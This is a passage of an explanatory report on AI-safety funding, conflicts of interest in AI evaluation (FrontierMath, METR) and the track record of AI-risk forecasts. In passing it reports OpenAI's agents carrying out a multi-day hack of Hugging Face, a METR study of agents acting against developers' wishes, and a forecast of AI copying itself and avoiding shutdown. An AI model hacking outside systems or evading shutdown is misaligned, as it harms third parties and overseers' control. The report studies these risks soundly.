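These findings apply only loosely to Coefficient Giving, which has no product to sell and funds organisations that run their own research. They apply more closely to an AI company that tests its own model or pays someone else to do it, because the company has the same reasons as a drug manufacturer to choose a favourable test and keep quiet about a bad result. The best-measured kind of sponsorship bias therefore gives more support to the view that industry money makes research too favourable to AI companies than to the view that charitable money makes it too alarming.

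For a grantmaker, the more relevant evidence is about which questions researchers ask. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% were about lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if every project was well designed and honestly reported, the public would have learned more about exercise than about processed food.

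No review like the one by Lundh and colleagues seems to exist for AI safety. It would need many pairs of studies that addressed the same question but had different sponsors, and Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that studies it didn't fund could be hard to find.

### The charge that money manufactures alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a persistent critic of AI "doomers", argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that effective altruists attracted donors and recruits by promoting malaria nets and then steered them towards AI. Weiss-Blatt quotes old forum discussions at length. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's other causes mattered only because they brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed they "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

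Weiss-Blatt also draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that the movement's inner circle directs donations to effective altruists instead of to the poor. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a similar complaint from the political left. The Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". According to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), critics see the attack as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

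Politico published the most influential account of the money's political reach in October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, and that the licensing rules some of them might favour would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. The report is good evidence that the funder had gained access to people who write policy. Showing that the money distorted the fellows' advice would require comparing it with the advice of similar experts with other funders.

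Alarm about AI mostly came before the money, so the money probably didn't create it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date MIRI's turn towards the dangers of AI to 2005, when the field depended on a small group of private donors. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. Quotations from 2011 to 2015 that Weiss-Blatt herself cites show that leading effective altruists already believed in the danger. They may also show that the movement was not fully candid with newcomers, but people who hid a belief because it was bad for fundraising can't have adopted it to raise funds.

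This defence is weaker for people who joined recently. A graduate choosing a career in 2026 can see that AI safety has money, and forum posts from 2012 are not evidence of what that graduate would believe without that funding.

Open Philanthropy paid for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, and their estimate of the risk was much lower than his. In *Why donate?*, METR tells potential supporters about its randomised trial, which showed that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. Results like these count against the charge that funders want only alarming findings. They can't rule out that alarming projects get funded a little more easily than reassuring ones, because nobody outside can see the proposals that funders turned down.

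In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell directs money to charities for the world's poor, so the commitment is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement uses global poverty only as a front.

Defenders also point out that opponents of regulation spend heavily. In 2025, Silicon Valley executives and investors put more than $100 million into a political network to resist AI rules. Its backers included the venture capital firm a16z and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #62* from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the other side. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. Politicians therefore hear from well-funded people on both sides, but this doesn't make either side's claims more reliable.

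### The charge that money softens criticism

The opposite charge is that the movement's money and friendships protect AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to those companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers the day after Anthropic priced its shares. The Center for AI Safety publishes AI Frontiers (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #51*). The centre has received grants from effective altruists and competes with other safety organisations for influence, so the essay is partly an argument within the field.

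Anthropic's fund, its staff's pledges and its matching contributions all consist of company shares. Canelakes reports that their combined value fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion within four days of the stock market debut. Each one-dollar drop in the share price reduces that value by about $1.6 billion. A charity that hopes for some of this money therefore stands to receive less if the price falls for any reason, including a report that Anthropic's models are dangerous.

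The same conflict affects individuals. When Carlsmith announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company. The commenter argued that someone who evaluates an AI's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their stake to a nonprofit deals with personal profit, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success.

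Some effective altruists expect the new donors to favour technical researchers who work alongside AI companies over campaigners who want to stop those companies. Once the money starts to move, people can test this by checking how much goes to organisations that call for a halt. Until the spring of 2027, any softening would have to come mainly from the hope of donations.

The evidence from existing grants is mixed. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI do research, and none mainly campaigns against AI companies, which fits the charge, but Tallinn's wish list of vetoes and off-switches does not. Coefficient Giving's staff also praise Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, for helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A funder that wanted to shield the whole industry would be unlikely to advertise that work. However, OpenAI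 is Anthropic's main rival, so an equally tough investigation of Anthropic would be a better test.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

The clearest case of a problem with company money involves Epoch AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced o3, which solved just over 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the test.

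A contractor for Epoch AI complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems hadn't known OpenAI was funding it. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as a separate check. Epoch AI could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. But the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company,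 so Besiroglu's explanation covered only part of the failure.

Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but outsiders couldn't rule it out, and for some weeks they didn't know they had a reason to ask. Even if nobody falsified a result, OpenAI, as the sponsor, could benefit by announcing an impressive score on a test that looked entirely independent. A drug company gets the same kind of benefit when a respected academic's name appears on a trial the company designed.

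The case gives little support to the claim that charitable donors manufacture alarm, since the sponsor was an AI company with a product to promote. But it shows that an organisation with many ties to effective altruism can put a company's wishes ahead of the public's need to know. A contractor raised the problem on the rationalists' own forum, which shows that the community's habit of arguing in public can expose such problems.

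Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data. Its list of paid work includes jobs for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI hired it again in 2026, partly to audit FrontierMath's data. On the same page, Epoch AI discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio, so its reserves grow when the industry does well.

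### METR's rules and its need for access

METR has stricter rules about money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. In a fundraising post on the EA Forum, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described a looser policy that allowed gifts from employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule keeps METR from depending directly on Anthropic's newly rich staff. But METR also receives money from pooled funds, and it is less clear how the rule applies when an employee gives to a fund that then chooses to support METR.

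METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes on its website as "significant free tokens". Barnes has acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Even if it paid to use the models, it would need permission to examine unreleased systems. It also competes for staff with companies that pay far more.

METR's early work shows how little an evaluator can do when companies set the terms. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under confidentiality agreements, had no right to publish its findings, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. A reader who had heard only that outside experts "tested" GPT-4 would have trusted the process more than METR did. In the post, METR asks people not to call these exercises audits.

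METR's position has since improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot report on the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. Because four rivals are taking part, a refusal by one would stand out, which gives METR some protection. But the companies could still withdraw, and a threat to do so might never become public.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of whether employees can speak freely to evaluators. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting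 its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to a trusted evaluator. But employees who don't know exactly what they may say to METR will tend to say less, whatever OpenAI intended. This would make METR's reports too reassuring, because employees are often the only ones who know what the evaluators failed to ask about.

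### What medicine's disclosure rules could add

Medical journals now commonly require authors to state what role a sponsor played in designing, conducting and publishing a study. Enforcement is often poor, according to TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, but Sismondo notes that most reports of clinical trials name the funder. Researchers could therefore sort thousands of trials by sponsor and find the bias, which was not visible in any single trial.

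AI safety has no general equivalent. Coefficient Giving and Epoch AI publish information about grants, and the EA Forum encourages authors to declare their interests, but people who post on LessWrong don't have to. A reader may have to search several websites to find out whether a report's funder owns shares in the company the report discusses. Pollard couldn't identify the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake, because the couple haven't disclosed its name.

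Naming the main funder wouldn't always be enough. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. A researcher could truthfully describe a grant from it as government funding, although its backers also include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Disclosure made sponsorship bias in medicine possible to measure but didn't remove it. Lundh and colleagues found the bias even though declaring a sponsor was already normal in the field. For AI evaluations, a useful disclosure would need to cover more than funding, including who chose the tests, who owned the questions, what the company supplied for free, whether it could delay or block publication, and whether any author held its shares. Epoch AI could have disclosed all of this in November 2024 if OpenAI's contract had allowed it to.

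## How the forecasts have turned out so far

Who paid for a forecast matters less once readers can compare it with what happened. Many forecasts about AI from the past 25 years can now be checked. Most concern how fast AI would improve, and very few concern catastrophe, so checking them tests only part of what these organisations claim.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

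Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast from 80,000 Hours. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage and had to explain them, and they wrote about five million words in total.

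Forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers needed other incentives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and sometimes paid participants for guessing what their peers would forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls the second method reciprocal scoring and recommends it for long-range questions. The method gives people a reason to think hard about what other well-informed people would conclude, but if everyone shares a mistake, it rewards people for predicting that mistake.

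The table gives the median answers. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The rows on AI show only the AI experts' answers.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
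| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

The last row suggests that the experts don't exaggerate every small risk. The two groups agreed where scientists have a long record to work from, but differed by a factor of eight on AI, where there is no such record.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

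In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blame the format, complaining of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and large teams of mostly anonymous strangers. One reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI, met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before.

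About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% figure for extinction therefore comes partly from the community whose claims it might seem to support.

Before seeing the results, Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He then lowered it only to 20–25%, partly because McCluskey's account made the sceptics' arguments sound weak. Alexander joked that he was following the participants' example, since neither group had changed its view on learning that the other disagreed.

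### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

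| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

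Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts. For the olympiad the ratio is 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the questions were independent, and a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, largely settled all of them. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1 (the fourth root of 65). That still favours the experts, who had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did.

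Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts made bigger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts on each subject expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of AI.

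On average, neither group's members beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Participants did show real skill, forecasting far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

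The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. Neither people who worry about AI nor sceptics can therefore claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

This may change as more answers come in. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. According to the report, language models drafted most of its text, which people then checked and revised.

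### Yudkowsky's hits and misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been making predictions about dangerous technology since the 1990s. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel deliberately lists the ones that look worst.

Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts were plainly wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought someone was virtually certain to misuse it, and that humanity's best hope was to build superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was designing a programming language called Flare for the purpose, but the team never built the AI.

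Yudkowsky made a third prediction in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined a small group of programmers in a basement who discover some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to improve its own code. The AI would then transform the world very quickly without much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and the content that an AI has to learn. Companies have since built the leading models with enormous amounts of both, so Hanson looks closer to right on this point. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson in some other respects.

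The rest of Garfinkel's list is arguments he thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much. One is that, because of a theorem about rational choice, a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were pursuing a single consistent goal. Rohin Shah and others have replied that the theorem implies little or nothing about how real AI systems will behave. Someone who still finds the argument convincing won't think Yudkowsky was wrong to trust it, so these items are weaker evidence than the dated predictions that failed.

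One objection is that Yudkowsky shouldn't be judged in his forties by what he wrote at 20, especially since he has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answers that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one, because both express great confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone. He adds that Yudkowsky's published regrets are mostly about having been slow to see the danger of AI rather than overconfident.

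In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he considered better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. This shift shows that Yudkowsky is persuasive and that informed people found his ideas worth adopting. But agreement among people who learned an idea from the same source is weak evidence that it is true, as the earlier example of the five alarmed researchers showed.

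Yudkowsky thinks that events have supported his views more than Hanson's, and that he saw the importance of AGI before most effective altruists did. The second claim is hard to deny, since few people in 2008 thought AGI deserved serious attention. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-written page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he also won a bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about AI's performance at the mathematical olympiad. One bet proves little, but the tournament's forecasters did badly on the same subject.

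Yudkowsky has therefore been much better at identifying an important technology than at predicting when it would arrive or how people would build it. His near-certainty that AI will kill everyone depends on his predictions about how people will build it, and that is where his record is weakest.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. The company's systems become better than any human programmer in March 2027, take over AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, and in the other, the company slows down and people stay in control. The project's team includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and Scott Alexander helped with the writing.

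One of the methods behind the dates extends METR's graph of how long a task AI can complete. If the length doubles at a steady rate, the graph shows exponential growth. *AI 2027* gave considerable weight to a faster possibility, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

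On this assumption, within five years AI would be able to complete tasks of any length, however weak it is today. The table compares how long AI would take to become able to complete 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, from two starting points.

| Longest task today | Steady doubling every six months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 32 months |
| 1 second | 115 months | 52 months |

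Dividing the starting ability by 3,600 delays the result by almost six years in the first column but only 20 months in the second. The result depends mostly on the assumption about acceleration and surprisingly little on the measurements.

The blogger titotal made this objection in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that AI 2027 gave little reason for choosing it. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but continued to defend the idea of acceleration. He argued that an AI that could do everything people can do would handle tasks of any length, so the graph would have to rise faster than an exponential at some point. That argument is fair, but it doesn't show that the faster rise has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

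Another team, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had doubts before publication. Its staff met Kokotajlo and Lifland, adapted their models and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive, because they expected research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention to slow progress (FutureSearch, 2026). A year later, one of the staff wrote that the story had seemed farfetched but that many of its specific predictions now looked "scarily close" to reality.

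During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their AGI forecasts later, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released an improved model, which forecasts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier still. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but two reversals in about a year suggest that readers shouldn't rely on the exact dates.

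### How its dates compare with events

The story's predictions for 2025 were specific enough to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that progress on the measurable ones ran at about 65% of the speed the project had predicted. If that pace continued, the story's superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after April 2025 instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 rather than December 2027. The real delay could be longer, because AI speeds up its own development in the story, so slower early progress would also postpone that acceleration.

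Other assessments have been more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (September 2025) put reality about one month behind the scenario, though its author admitted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which is independent of the project, gives each prediction its own page with the evidence for and against it. This is more useful than a single percentage because readers can see which predictions failed.

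One failed forecast was about how much AI helps programmers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026), apparently one of the authors, says the story overstated this for early 2025 because METR had not yet published its trial, in which programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. The commenter thinks the grading may therefore be too harsh, since AI's help did grow during the year. But the story's later events depend on AI speeding up research, so this mistake matters more than one about a test score.

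In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up a fictional company's research by 50% in early 2026. The actual evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The story describes this kind of sudden acceleration, but METR's figure doesn't show how much of it came from AI doing the research. Epoch AI tested AI's research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

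By December 2026, *AI 2027* had been right that progress would be very fast, but its dates had been somewhat too early. The tournament's forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Anyone who planned for the *AI 2027* schedule would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who relied on the median superforecaster of 2022, although *AI 2027* drew on about two and a half more years of evidence.

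### What forecasters expected by mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

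These dates are much later than those in *AI 2027*, partly because the institute set a demanding standard. An AI must outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A system could transform programming and mathematics years before meeting it.

Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts on every question. The institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Panellists also forecast how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early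 version of Anthropic's Mythos, which was most of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised an earlier panel question that asked people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no "none of these" option. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no accurate answer. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after criticism of how it had presented the question, and that titotal then explained the error at length.

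The panel's experts and superforecasters both thought AI would matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Most of them still expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive (57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters, compared with 42% of the public).

### From capability to catastrophe

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was the most famous of several major proofs that AI produced that year. Many in the rationalist community had expected AI to improve quickly, and they deserve credit for being right. Those who called AI progress hype should trust their judgement less.

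But a correct forecast about what AI can do doesn't by itself confirm a forecast about what AI will do to people. Suppose Dana and Femi both think in 2022 that fast and slow progress are equally likely. Dana puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow. Femi says 1% and 0.2%. Their overall estimates are:

- Dana: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%
- Femi: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.6%

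By 2026 Dana and Femi know that progress is fast, and both are more worried. Dana's estimate rises to 20% and Femi's to 1%, so Dana's is still 20 times as high. Knowing how fast AI is progressing can't settle their disagreement, which is about what happens after AI becomes powerful.

After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%. Their error about the speed of progress explains some of the gap, but they also had other reasons for doubting that AI would kill everyone.

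A follow-up project in 2023 looked for those reasons. According to a summary on the EA Forum, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped to find the worried participants. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

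The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the worried group gave an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals.

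Fast progress is relevant to the sceptics' case because much of their calm about this century comes from expecting the danger to arrive late. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm at some time in the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. If AI keeps beating their forecasts, that reason for calm gets weaker, and people will have less time to prepare.

The proofs are little evidence of whether an AI would turn on people. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians can use the result without trusting the AI. There is no similar way to check an AI's plan for running a company or a power grid. Evidence about how AI systems behave when nobody checks them, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, is more relevant to the risk of catastrophe than any theorem.

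### Dated claims about catastrophe

Some forecasts do concern catastrophe, or something close to it, and have a deadline.

| Claim | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 2030 | The sceptics in the follow-up project gave it about 1% |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | The tournament's superforecasters gave it 0.01% |
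| AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 | Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan |
| AI kills everyone | 2036 | Evan Hubinger gave it more than 10% |

The first claim is the most useful, because people would still be around to learn from the answer. Karger told Rodriguez that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should hardly change. For the numbers to be consistent, the new estimate x must satisfy

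0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%,

which makes x about 0.09%. The worried group would also become less worried if years of further progress produced no such finding. Even so, this was one of the best tests the participants could devise, and they expected its result to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A warning can also change the outcome, which makes the other claims harder to score. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the project, and three said they did so because officials and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. If governments respond to a forecast of disaster and no disaster happens, the forecaster may have been wrong about the danger, or the response may have prevented it. To tell these apart, forecasters would have to state in advance which precautions would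 lower their estimates, and by how much.

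## Whether people outside these organisations say the same

Forecasting records can't yet show who is right about AI catastrophe, so it helps to know whether outsiders share the worry. Their agreement is the strongest evidence when outsiders and these organisations formed the belief independently, without getting it from one another or from a common source.

The arithmetic is the same as for the five alarmed researchers. Say someone starts with a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and hears from three witnesses, each of whom would triple the odds alone. The probability rises to about 21% if the witnesses reached their views separately, but only to about 3% if all three are repeating one source. Most outsiders fall in between. If the second and third witnesses heard the argument from the first and then checked part of it, each might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, and the probability would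 be about 6%.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Neither owes his reputation to the rationalists or to effective altruism.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He had come to think that digital minds might be better than biological ones, because a thousand copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all by exchanging numbers, whereas people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words. That argument came from his own field, but his account of why such a mind would be dangerous is less original. He says that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon learn that more control helps with almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro published a version of this argument in 2008, and it spread through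 Yudkowsky's circle and through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hinton's view that AI could overtake people is therefore independent of these organisations, but his view that it would then take control is only partly so.

His estimate of 10% to 20% also partly reflects other people's views, which in his case lowered it. In 2024 he said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, and that he gave the lower range to allow for the views of people who were less worried.

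Bengio says that ChatGPT changed his mind about AI risk. He had already read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about controlling AI by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell had asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded in their goal in a 1995 textbook, before either community existed, but his research centre opened in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with donors that included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. He had been warning about AI in public for two years by then, so those donations can't explain his change of mind. But he now runs an organisation that depends partly on the same donors as the groups he seems to corroborate.

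### Two official bodies

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on it, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report gives no probability of extinction. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that the systems of the time couldn't cause this but were improving at relevant skills such as working unsupervised.

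The international review is far more cautious than anything MIRI publishes. It supports the view that loss of control deserves serious study, but gives no support to the view that extinction is the default outcome. Much of its evidence comes from existing research, including measurements by METR and Epoch AI. A minister who reads METR's graph and then finds it in the review has therefore not found independent confirmation of it.

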